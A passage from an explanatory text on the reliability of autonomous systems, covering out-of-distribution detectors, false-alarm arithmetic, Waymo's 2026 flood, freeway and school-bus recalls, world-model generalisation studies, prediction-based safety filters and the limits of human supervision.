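Many detectors reduce each input to one number and flag the input if that number crosses a threshold. The simplest use the model's confidence. A classifier produces a raw score z for each possible answer, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The detector takes the largest of these numbers and flags the input if it is below, say, 0.7. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a largest value of 0.94, so the system goes ahead. Scores of 1.2, 1 and 0.8 give only 0.40, so the detector flags the input.

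This check needs almost no extra computing, but it misses how high or low the raw scores are overall, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give 0.94, although all three are far lower, which can be a sign that the input resembles none of the possible answers. Energy-based detectors keep this information by using the logarithm of the sum in the formula, which is 4.1 for the first set of scores and −5.9 for the last.

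Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples. They use the model's internal features, the numbers that one of its later layers computes from the input. Let φ(x) be the list of features for input x, μₖ the average list for training examples of class k, and Σ a table of how much the features vary, separately and together. A common measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, is

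$$D(x) = \min_k \,(\varphi(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (\varphi(x)-\mu_k)$$

Suppose there is one class with two independent features, which have averages of 10 and 20 and standard deviations of 1 and 4. An input with features 10 and 28 is two standard deviations from the average on the second feature, so D is 2² = 4. An input with features 15 and 20 is closer to the average in ordinary distance, but it is five standard deviations away on the first feature, so D is 5² = 25. If the features follow bell curves, a threshold of 7 flags about 3% of familiar inputs. With that threshold, the detector would accept the first input and flag the second.

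Researchers usually call both methods OOD detection, but Dario and colleagues count them as model-scope monitors because they use numbers that the model itself produces. Both methods can therefore miss a change that the model's features don't record. Suppose the animal classifier's features record only the background. A photograph of a cow on sand then has the same features as any other sandy photograph, so it is close to the training examples and the classifier's confidence is high. Neither detector flags the photograph, and the classifier names the wrong animal.

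### Domains described in human terms

Even a monitor that works perfectly may be checking for the wrong boundary. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that engineers describe a domain by the things that matter to people, such as rain and road markings, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers. The conditions that make the network fail may therefore be quite different from those in the description. They give the example of an image-recognition model that labelled street art as a bus. Engineers would probably not think to include street art in their description of a city street.

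Another cited example is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A test car's driving system kept reclassifying a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle, and it lost information about the pedestrian's path each time. The safety driver was distracted and the system gave no warning.

The runway experiment offers some support for their argument. Heavy fog, which any pilot would list as a hazard, raised the model's error rate from 20.2% to 29.3%, while light image noise raised it to 31.9%. The fog was artificial, and the two kinds of damage aren't directly comparable in strength, but a list of conditions that are hard for pilots would have been a poor guide to what was hard for this model.

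Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers use the human description to design the system, then probe the trained network to find where it actually works. The results would show where to add monitors and other safeguards. Engineers would retrain the network only to close a serious gap that no other measure could address, partly because each update can move the boundary and require a new safety analysis. They would also have to translate their findings about the network into conditions that a sensor can measure. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is.

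### Rare conditions and false alarms

Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare, so detection is much less useful than its detection and false-alarm rates suggest. Suppose 1% of a system's 1,000,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and its detector flags 80% of those and 3% of the rest. It would flag 8,000 unfamiliar inputs and 29,700 familiar ones, so about 79% of its flags would be false alarms.

| | Unfamiliar | Familiar | Total |
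|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 29,700 | 37,700 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 960,300 | 962,300 |

Only 21% of the flags are correct. If a person spends one minute on each flag, reviewing them all takes 628 hours, including 495 hours on false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.8% and still catch 80% of the unfamiliar inputs. If only one input in 10,000 were unfamiliar, just 80 of about 30,000 flags would be correct.

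The detector may still be worth having. It reduces the unfamiliar share of the inputs the system handles from 1% to 0.2%, and the system still does 96% of its work. Suppose the system fails on half of unfamiliar inputs and 1% of familiar ones. A flagged input then has an 11% chance of causing an error, so refusing it is worthwhile if an error is at least nine times as harmful as a refusal. A delivery robot easily meets that condition if refusing only means stopping on the pavement for a minute, but an aircraft may not if refusing means losing its guidance just before touchdown.

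### What theory allows

A better detector would improve these figures, but there are limits to what any detector can learn from familiar data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that training a detector only on familiar inputs doesn't, in general, guarantee that it will approach the best possible performance for every kind of unfamiliar input.

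The problem is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a brightness reading of 50 can come from a normal scene or from a faulty camera. Whether to flag it depends on which source produces that reading more often, but the training data contain only normal scenes. Two fleets could have identical training data and need opposite decisions because one has far more faulty cameras. Collecting more normal scenes would not help either fleet.

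A system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs under extra conditions, for example if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the training procedure can produce any boundary between the two groups. The number of possible digital images is finite but astronomically large, and real training procedures can produce a much more limited range of boundaries. A claim that a detector will work therefore depends on an assumption about the unfamiliar inputs, much as Ben-David and colleagues' bound depends on an assumption about λ.

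Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) obtained a stronger guarantee in *Beyond Perturbations* by giving the learner a batch of the new inputs, without labels, as well as labelled training examples. The learner may abstain, and the new inputs can come from any source, including someone trying to fool the system. The guarantee limits the share of new inputs that the system accepts but misclassifies, and the share of familiar inputs that it refuses. Both shares shrink towards zero as the two sets of examples grow, provided the family of possible classifiers isn't too complex.

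The algorithm first finds a classifier that fits the training data. It then searches for others that agree with the first on the training data but disagree with it on many of the new inputs, and it leaves unclassified any inputs on which they disagree. Marcus's network, which was trained on even numbers, shows why this can work. Copying the last digit and always making it 0 both fit the training data equally well, but the two rules give different answers for every odd number. The algorithm could therefore use an unlabelled batch of odd numbers to detect that the training data doesn't determine the correct outputs for them.

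The guarantee assumes that a single rule in the family gives the right answer for both old and new inputs, which excludes concept shift. It also puts no fixed limit on how many new inputs the system refuses, so a learner given only odd numbers might refuse them all. The system also needs the batch before it can decide. A clinic with a new scanner could collect a month of images first, while specialists read them as usual, but a taxi that encounters a flood for the first time has to act within seconds.

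### Waymo's floods and freeway closures

Waymo's cars met several such conditions in 2026. On 20 April an empty taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt.

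The car had detected the flood but responded to it wrongly. On faster roads, Waymo's software could slow for a possibly impassable flood without stopping, and a better flood detector would not have corrected this.

Waymo responded by narrowing the operating domain. On the same day, it began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It then issued a recall covering 3,791 vehicles, which for Waymo means changing the software or operating limits of cars it owns. The new limits reduced the need for each car to judge the water itself but did not end the problem. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its taxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

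On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were under construction. Waymo attributed this to wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". That explanation doesn't specify how many of the seven cars had detected the construction zone. Better perception would help cars that missed the cones, but not cars that detected them and drove through anyway, which need different priorities.

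Waymo stopped freeway service again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. To address both causes, its update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. The filing dates the first return to freeways to 25 June, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives July.

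The problem recurred in the autumn. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department as saying the Burlingame entries happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions implemented following similar incidents".

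The DMV had no power over freeways outside California, but Waymo also suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). To lift the ban, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that on 20 November the company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source that summarises the filings, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

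The other recall concerned junctions where people direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had obeyed an officer's signal, but something then blocked its view of the officer and it had a collision. AutoSpies adds that the car had stopped as instructed and moved off when the junction looked clear. If that is right, the car recognised the instruction but did not keep following it once it could no longer see the officer. Waymo finished updating its software for this problem on 6 November.

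### School buses

A car can also fail in a situation that is clearly within its operating domain. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and these buses are common on the city streets where Waymo offers rides. An operating-domain monitor should not flag one.

Waymo's cars generally recognised the school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then moved off before its lights went out or its stop arm folded away. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed the system not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, and that the system sometimes treated the car as being in the bus's way and moved it on. This design rule overrode the law that protects children around school buses.

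Waymo installed a correction across the fleet in November 2025 and filed the recall that December. A year later, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the correction had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said every affected car had the new software. In Austin alone, the school district recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing.

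Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. It also says that the freeway incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and that it is working with the DMV to resume service. According to Potter, the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo's good overall crash record also counts in its favour, but the human benchmark it is compared with excludes freeways. Repeated entries into construction zones are a warning even without a crash, because whether anyone was hurt depended partly on where the workers were standing.

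### Evidence that would settle the question

The published incidents aren't enough to work out how often Waymo's cars fail to recognise a closed lane, because nobody outside the company knows how many closed lanes the cars have encountered. The 11 incidents that AutoSpies counts would mean a failure rate of 10% if the cars had encountered 110 closed lanes, but 0.01% if they had encountered 110,000.

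Measuring the rate would require a list of closures compiled independently of the cars' detections. Road agencies' records could supply much of it. For each closure a car approached, Waymo's logs would then show whether the car recognised it, from how far away, and what the car did. Scoring recognition and action separately would show which of them an update had improved. The logs would also have to include false alarms, because a car that stops for stray cones also creates a hazard.

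For conditions that appear on no list, reviewers could instead examine a random sample of the inputs the monitor did not flag. In the invented example, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 21 unfamiliar inputs, enough for a rough estimate of how many the monitor misses. Testers outside the company could also stage conditions without telling the developers beforehand, and repeat the tests after each update.

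By the rule of three, supporting a claim that cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take 3,000 separate closures without an entry. A hundred cars running the same software that safely pass the same cones on the same night provide little more evidence than one car.

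## Do world models hold where the training data ran out?

A car that recognises a flood still has to predict what will happen if it drives on. World models are meant to help here, as the stopping-distance formula did on a wet road. People wrote that formula, but most current world models learn their rules from recordings. A learned model can fit every recording and still contain the wrong rule, as Marcus's network did with even numbers. Tests of whether world models lower f, the failure rate on unfamiliar cases, therefore have to use conditions outside those the models learned from.

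### Taxi routes, orbits and videos

The best-known negative results date from 2024 and 2025 and come from models that are small or old by present standards. The tests are still instructive because the researchers knew all the rules of each world and could compare the models with them.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of directions, such as "east, north, north". They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next direction. The models never received the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Even so, a model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of start and end points that were not in its training data.

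The team tested whether the models had learned the map by comparing routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination. On the true map, exactly the same directions can follow any of these routes. The model trained on shortest routes often allowed different ones, and scored 0.10 on a scale where the true map scores 1. The team also drew the maps implied by the models' routes, and these had streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over other streets. Adding random errors to true routes at the models' error rate damaged the map far less, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

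The team then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there. The table shows how many routes were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
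| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of such routes would include at least one. Roughly a third failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to make a route fail in most cases.

An ordinary test would have missed all this, because every model's preferred next turn was legal almost 100% of the time. Vafa and colleagues describe a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They also gave language models small seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every one, but scored only 0.21 for consistency between descriptions that allow the same seating arrangements.

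Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else. The second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a transformer would make the same step from orbits to force. The team trained one on simulated orbits, and it accurately predicted planets' positions even in new solar systems. They then gave it a few examples of the force on a planet and had it predict the force elsewhere. A few examples should have been enough if the model had already organised its predictions around Newton's law. Instead, its predictions followed a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the data the team used.

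The model still got the orbits right, so its rule was good enough for the task it had learned, but the rule failed on a closely related one. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model, still failed this way after training on 20 billion units of data, and that the reason remained unclear.

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested video generators on simulated objects moving in two dimensions. The models generalised perfectly to new cases within the range of the training data. Larger models and more data helped with new combinations of familiar features but didn't prevent failure outside that range. There, the models imitated the closest training example, with colour counting most towards closeness, followed by size, velocity and shape. A model trained on red balls and blue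 squares would therefore probably treat a blue ball like a square.

Newer video models still make physical errors in tests. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that models do worse when several laws act in turn, with the speed and position produced by one becoming the starting point for the next. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws. *Principia* (2026) shows generated clips in which an extra ball appears during a fall or rolling cylinders turn into other objects, though in another clip a solid cylinder correctly beats a hollow one. *Principia* also tested models that interpret images and text, and the larger Gemini and Qwen models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same families.

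### When the evidence contradicts the usual rule

A model can fail to change its prediction even when a video contains all the information it needs. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called TailWorld. In its simpler version, a disc hits a movable pillar. The two objects always look the same, but their bounciness and relative mass vary, so only a collision reveals how they will behave.

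The model receives a video of a collision, then half a second of motion from a different starting position, before anything touches. It has to predict the next five seconds. Xiao and colleagues calculated two futures from that starting position, one under the rule in the video and one under a rule that was common in training. In the most unbalanced version, the common rule appeared in training 16 times as often as the rare one.

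In the example shown, a competing simulator called MaNGO produced a path closer to the common rule than to the rule in the video. This is consistent with a learned bias, but it is only one example. The main results measure overall accuracy, which can be poor for other reasons. In the two-dimensional scenes, MaNGO's positions were off by 0.18 metres on average, compared with 0.09 metres for the team's own system, RIFT. Two large video generators, Cosmos and Wan, were off by 0.44 and 0.47 metres, but neither was trained on the task.

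RIFT works out how well each known rule explains the video and adjusts for how common the rule was in training. If E is the cost of explaining the video with a given rule and n is the number of times that rule came up in training, it chooses the rule with the lowest value of

$$E - \tau \log n$$

Developers set τ, which controls how much a rule's frequency counts. If one rule is 16 times as common as another, the rarer rule wins only if it fits the video better by more than τ × log 16, or about 2.8τ. If τ is zero, only the fit to the video matters.

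The common rule is the best guess when the video is unclear and conditions resemble those in training. Preferring it becomes harmful when what was common in training becomes less so, as with the program that learned about flu in winter and overdiagnosed it in July. RIFT also needs a demonstration, which a car on an icy road might not get until it first skids. Without a demonstration, RIFT's errors were higher than its competitors'.

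### What would have happened otherwise

After an accident, investigators want to know whether a different action would have prevented it. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what actually happened can't answer this question by itself, however much data it has, because each event shows the result of only one action.

Suppose a robot can use either of two grips and drops 10% of cups with each. Both grips might fail on the same slippery cups, so changing grip would make no difference. Or they might fail on different cups, so changing grip would save every cup the robot now drops but make it drop a different 10%. The records are the same in both cases, because the robot never lifts the same cup twice in exactly the same circumstances. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) conclude in *WhatIf* that such data can reveal the average effect of changing actions, but not how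 often the change would do harm.

This doesn't rule out planning with a world model. Before it acts, the robot needs to know how often each grip fails, and it can still learn this if it has tried both grips and no hidden factor influenced both its choice of grip and the result. The proof concerns a further question about one particular event, which matters for telling a bad decision from bad luck.

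The paper also gives an approximate answer that works for many physical systems. Let m(a) be the result that the model predicts on average for action a from a given starting point. If the system took action a and the actual result was y, the estimated result of another action b is

$$y + \bigl[m(b) - m(a)\bigr]$$

For example, a model predicts that a boat heading east will move 10 metres east, but a hidden current also carries it 3 metres north. For a westward heading, the model predicts 10 metres west, and the formula adds the same 3 metres north. This assumes that the current would have pushed the boat equally far on the other course.

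This is nearly true if the action and the disturbance are separate forces and the motion is smooth. The boat's heading then affects the current's push only by moving the boat to a slightly different place, and the boat doesn't move far in a short time. The upper limit on the error, as a share of the uncertainty the disturbance causes, shrinks with the square of the time step, so halving the step cuts the limit to about a quarter.

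Smoothness alone doesn't make the approximation accurate. Suppose robots' motors deliver the full command on average, but one robot's worn motor delivers only half. When told to move 10 centimetres, that robot moves 5. It would have moved 10 if told to move 20, but the formula gives 5 + 20 − 10 = 15. The approximation can also fail when objects collide, because a tiny change in position can decide whether they touch.

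In four simulated systems, the model with the correction explained 86–96% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes, up from 38–46% without it. In 35–69% of cases, the correction also helped find, after an attempt, an action that would have reached the goal. A planner that had the exact simulator but no information about the outcome found one in 14–23% of cases. The method can therefore help a system learn from a failure, but only after the system has observed it.

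### Which built-in structure helps

The convolutional network that copied odd numbers succeeded because its designers had built in the right assumption. In *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) investigated which assumptions help with which kinds of failure. They trained simulators on three bodies attracting one another by gravity. They ran the simulators for 2,000 steps, 100 times as many as in training, and also tested whether the simulators could predict motion if gravity pushed bodies apart.

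One assumption was conservation of energy. The network learns a formula for energy, and the rule for moving the simulation forward keeps a quantity very close to that energy almost constant. The other assumption was that gravity's strength, G, multiplies everything else in the interaction:

$$V = G \, U(q)$$

Here V is the potential energy, q is the bodies' positions, and the network learns U from attractive gravity alone. The forces come from the slope of V, so changing the sign of G reverses every force. The researchers call this a factored model. They tried every combination of the two assumptions.

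| Conserves learned energy | Factored | Energy error after 2,000 steps | Follows repulsive gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | More than 10,000 | No |
| Yes | No | 3.9 | No |
| No | Yes | More than 10,000 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 1.7 | Yes |

The energy error is measured as a multiple of the starting energy, so even the best simulator was off by 170%. Conservation kept the simulation from blowing up but did not make it accurate. Simply penalising energy errors in training gave a much smaller error than conservation after 100 steps (0.011 compared with 0.40), but that error had reached at least 115 after 2,000 steps.

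The factored simulator could predict repulsion because people had specified how G enters the law. If they had specified it incorrectly, the simulator would have extrapolated incorrectly too. Factoring G also gave no advantage when the researchers changed the bodies' masses, which they had not factored.

*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same group, extends this to simulated electromagnetic fields and shallow water. When gravity in the water simulation rose from 1.0 to 1.5, the factored model stayed as accurate as before, while models without that structure failed. When the researchers changed an exponent in the law for pressure without telling the model how the exponent enters the law, the error grew about a billionfold. A version given the missing rule succeeded.

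The model still returns a prediction for the questions that the paper says it "refuses", so someone has to realise that it lacks the relevant rule. Larger models without the built-in structure, with up to 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers), did not reliably predict what would happen when the sign of the charge changed. But the researchers describe their scaling results as inconclusive, and commercial models are far larger. All of these systems were simulations whose laws people already knew. Nobody has an equation for what a construction worker will do next, so an engineer cannot supply one as they could for gravity.

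### Planning with a wrong model

An inaccurate prediction becomes dangerous when a planner acts on it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's safety problems, points out that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. In its hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle it can no longer see. The robot's model loses track of the obstacle and predicts a clear path, which the planner then chooses.

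Searching through more options makes this worse. Suppose one movement in 1,000 is dangerous but gets an excellent score from the model. A robot that chose at random would almost never pick it. A planner, however, picks the movement with the best score. If it compares 800 random movements, as V-JEPA 2's does in each round, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them is dangerous. With 3,000 movements, the chance rises to 95%. The model may be accurate on average and still be wrong about the action the planner selects.

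Some robots have a safety filter that replaces a proposed action with a cautious one if the proposed action's predicted consequences look unsafe. But a filter that relies on the same wrong model can approve the same bad action. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares two ways of dealing with this.

An earlier method, UNISafe, uses several predictors and treats a situation as unfamiliar when they disagree. It then counts unfamiliar situations as unsafe. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the sensors show a moment later. The recent errors determine a radius r around the next predicted state, and the filter acts on the worst safety score within that radius:

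$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert \le r} V(z)$$

V(z) is the model's safety score for state z. When predictions are accurate, r is small and the filter rarely interferes. In the simulations, once the filter has enough data, it starts with a target of making r large enough to cover 80% of past errors. This target then rises by four percentage points after each error larger than r and drops by one after each error within r. A fixed maximum limits r.

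Cao and Bansal first tested a simulated car in an area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's predictors were all wrong in the same way, so they continued to agree until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter detected a sharp rise in prediction error as soon as the car entered the area, and it steered the car away from the obstacle.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the researchers changed the timing of the model's predictions or delayed its camera images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stopped the arm from finishing. Cao and Bansal's filter completed more tasks than any other method they tested. It had more failures than UNISafe but far fewer than the remaining filters. Cao and Bansal note that an unfinished task does less harm than a broken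 vase, which is also a reason to prefer UNISafe where failures are very harmful.

They also ran 480 trials in which a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When camera images were delayed, UNISafe rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best competing filter. It also did well when something jerked the tomato out of the pan. These trials replayed recorded movements, so they couldn't reproduce the stalling seen in simulation.

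Cao and Bansal say that their filter offers no formal guarantee of safety. For the simulated arm, their theorem gives 95% confidence that errors exceed the radius on at most 30% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. The theorem assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not be true after a distribution shift. The filter also has to observe at least one bad prediction before it can react. That may leave a car enough time to brake on a slippery road, but an aircraft that misjudges the runway may be unable to recover.

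### The case for broad training

The taxi experiment also contains evidence that broad training can work. The model trained on random wandering produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were subject to detours, while the models trained on shortest routes failed completely. The amount of data probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The random-wandering model had the most data, but the model trained on shortest routes with varied traffic had about ten times as much as the one trained on plain shortest routes and did no better with detours. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where a model trained on artificial games coped with unexpected moves and one trained on championship games failed immediately.

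Random wandering includes many turns that a sensible driver would never make, so detours become familiar. In terms of expected harm, broad training lowers q, the share of unfamiliar cases, which can make a system reliable even if its world model is flawed. The wandering model's implied map was still incoherent, and it passed only half of the tests of whether it recognised that two routes led to the same situation. When three quarters of its turns were subject to detours, only 74% of its routes were valid.

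Recent general-purpose models offer stronger evidence. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, where they have to work out what to do by acting. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models.

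Either figure refutes the claim that learned systems can't adapt to anything new. The gain in six months was enormous, and sceptics who rely on the taxi-route evidence from 2024 must account for it. The gap between the two harnesses also shows that adaptation depends on the software around a model, which developers can improve without retraining the model. The scores don't show whether Astra built an accurate model of each environment or succeeded in some other way. Richens and colleagues' theorems suggest that an agent this general has learned something about how its environments work, but their bound allows it to be badly wrong about rare events.

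A high score is also weak evidence that a system will avoid rare, serious failures. In a test environment, a system can try actions and see what happens because a bad move hurts nobody, but a car can't safely find out how deep a flood is by driving into it. Even a system that solved 300 new environments without a failure could, by the rule of three, still fail in 1% of such environments. That failure rate would be far too high for a taxi service, even though it would be excellent on a test.

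Simulation is another way to broaden training. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator that could generate flooded streets, and in April one of its cars drove into a real flood. This doesn't show that the simulator failed. Waymo may not have used simulated floods to prepare that car's software, the simulated water may have been unrealistic, or the tests may have followed the same rule that told the car to slow down without stopping. The announcement and the recall report don't provide enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

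### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would vary world models and breadth of training separately. Researchers could train four driving systems, two on a narrow set of conditions and two on a broad one. In each pair, one system would plan with a world model and the other would go straight from camera images to actions. Both would have the same data and computing power. Comparisons so far rarely separate the two factors. V-JEPA 2 and Octo, for instance, had learned from different data when they were compared.

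Testers would then test all four systems in conditions that neither training set contained, such as standing water, and keep those conditions secret until training was over. If the narrowly trained system with a world model did much better than its counterpart, the world model would be helping with unfamiliar cases. If the difference disappeared between the broadly trained systems, developers could get the same benefit by collecting more varied data. Testers would also need to record what each system predicted, to separate wrong predictions from bad decisions based on right ones.

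The rarer the failures, the more trials researchers need. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a world model cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 independent trials of each system. To detect a drop from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, they would need about 470,000 of each. Most of those would have to be simulated, so researchers would first have to show, through tests on real flooded roads, that the simulator models floods accurately.

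## Do people catch the failures?

When a monitor misses an unfamiliar case and the system's predictions about it are wrong, only a person can still prevent the harm. In the formula for expected harm, c is the share of failures that people catch in time. A company can hire supervisors and give them detailed duties without knowing whether c is 90% or 10%.

Psychologists and engineers have identified four main reasons why people may catch few of an AI system's failures. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. People also become less vigilant when they watch for a long time without anything happening. Even when they are paying attention, they miss rare events more often than common ones. Finally, people lose skill at work that a machine now does for them.

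People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If reviewers of an AI system behaved the same way, reducing its error rate from 50% to 1% would reduce the errors they miss from 3.5% of cases to 0.3%. The better system would still be much safer, but uncaught errors would fall about 12-fold, compared with a 50-fold fall in the system's own errors.

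Studies of reviewers can hide this effect by including far more errors or disease than reviewers see in real work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer to study how high prevalence affects radiologists. By comparison, standard reading in the MASAI trial found about five cancers per 1,000 women.

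### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider its human operators unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Designers also ask the operators to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

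People are poorly suited to monitoring machines. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If the machine makes decisions faster or from more information than a person can, the operator can't check them in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over is even harder. An operator who has been controlling a plant by hand knows its current state and how it has responded in the last few minutes, but one who has been watching has to work this out first, often during an emergency. Manual skill also fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may be clumsy when the situation calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation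 would not have that experience.

Operators may need the most training for the systems that fail least, because those systems give them the least practice. Bainbridge based this argument on psychology and industrial experience, and did not measure the size of the effect. It applies most strongly to people who must take over quickly, such as pilots, and less to a doctor who can spend ten minutes on an X-ray.

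### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the 2019 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings.

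The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action so that false alarms wouldn't cause sudden braking, and it relied on the driver to step in. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking. The software's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be useful.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph and covered about 17 metres in that second. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

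It found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly and failing to deal with automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes with trusting a machine. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It recorded video inside the car but rarely checked whether drivers were paying attention. Its safety design therefore depended on c being close to 100%, but the company did little to find out whether it was.

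Driver-supervised systems, which steer and brake while the driver stays responsible, give the same job to ordinary customers. In April 2024, the safety regulator NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in which it found at least 13 fatal crashes apparently involving foreseeable driver misuse. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to pay attention, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether that remedy was adequate. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road.

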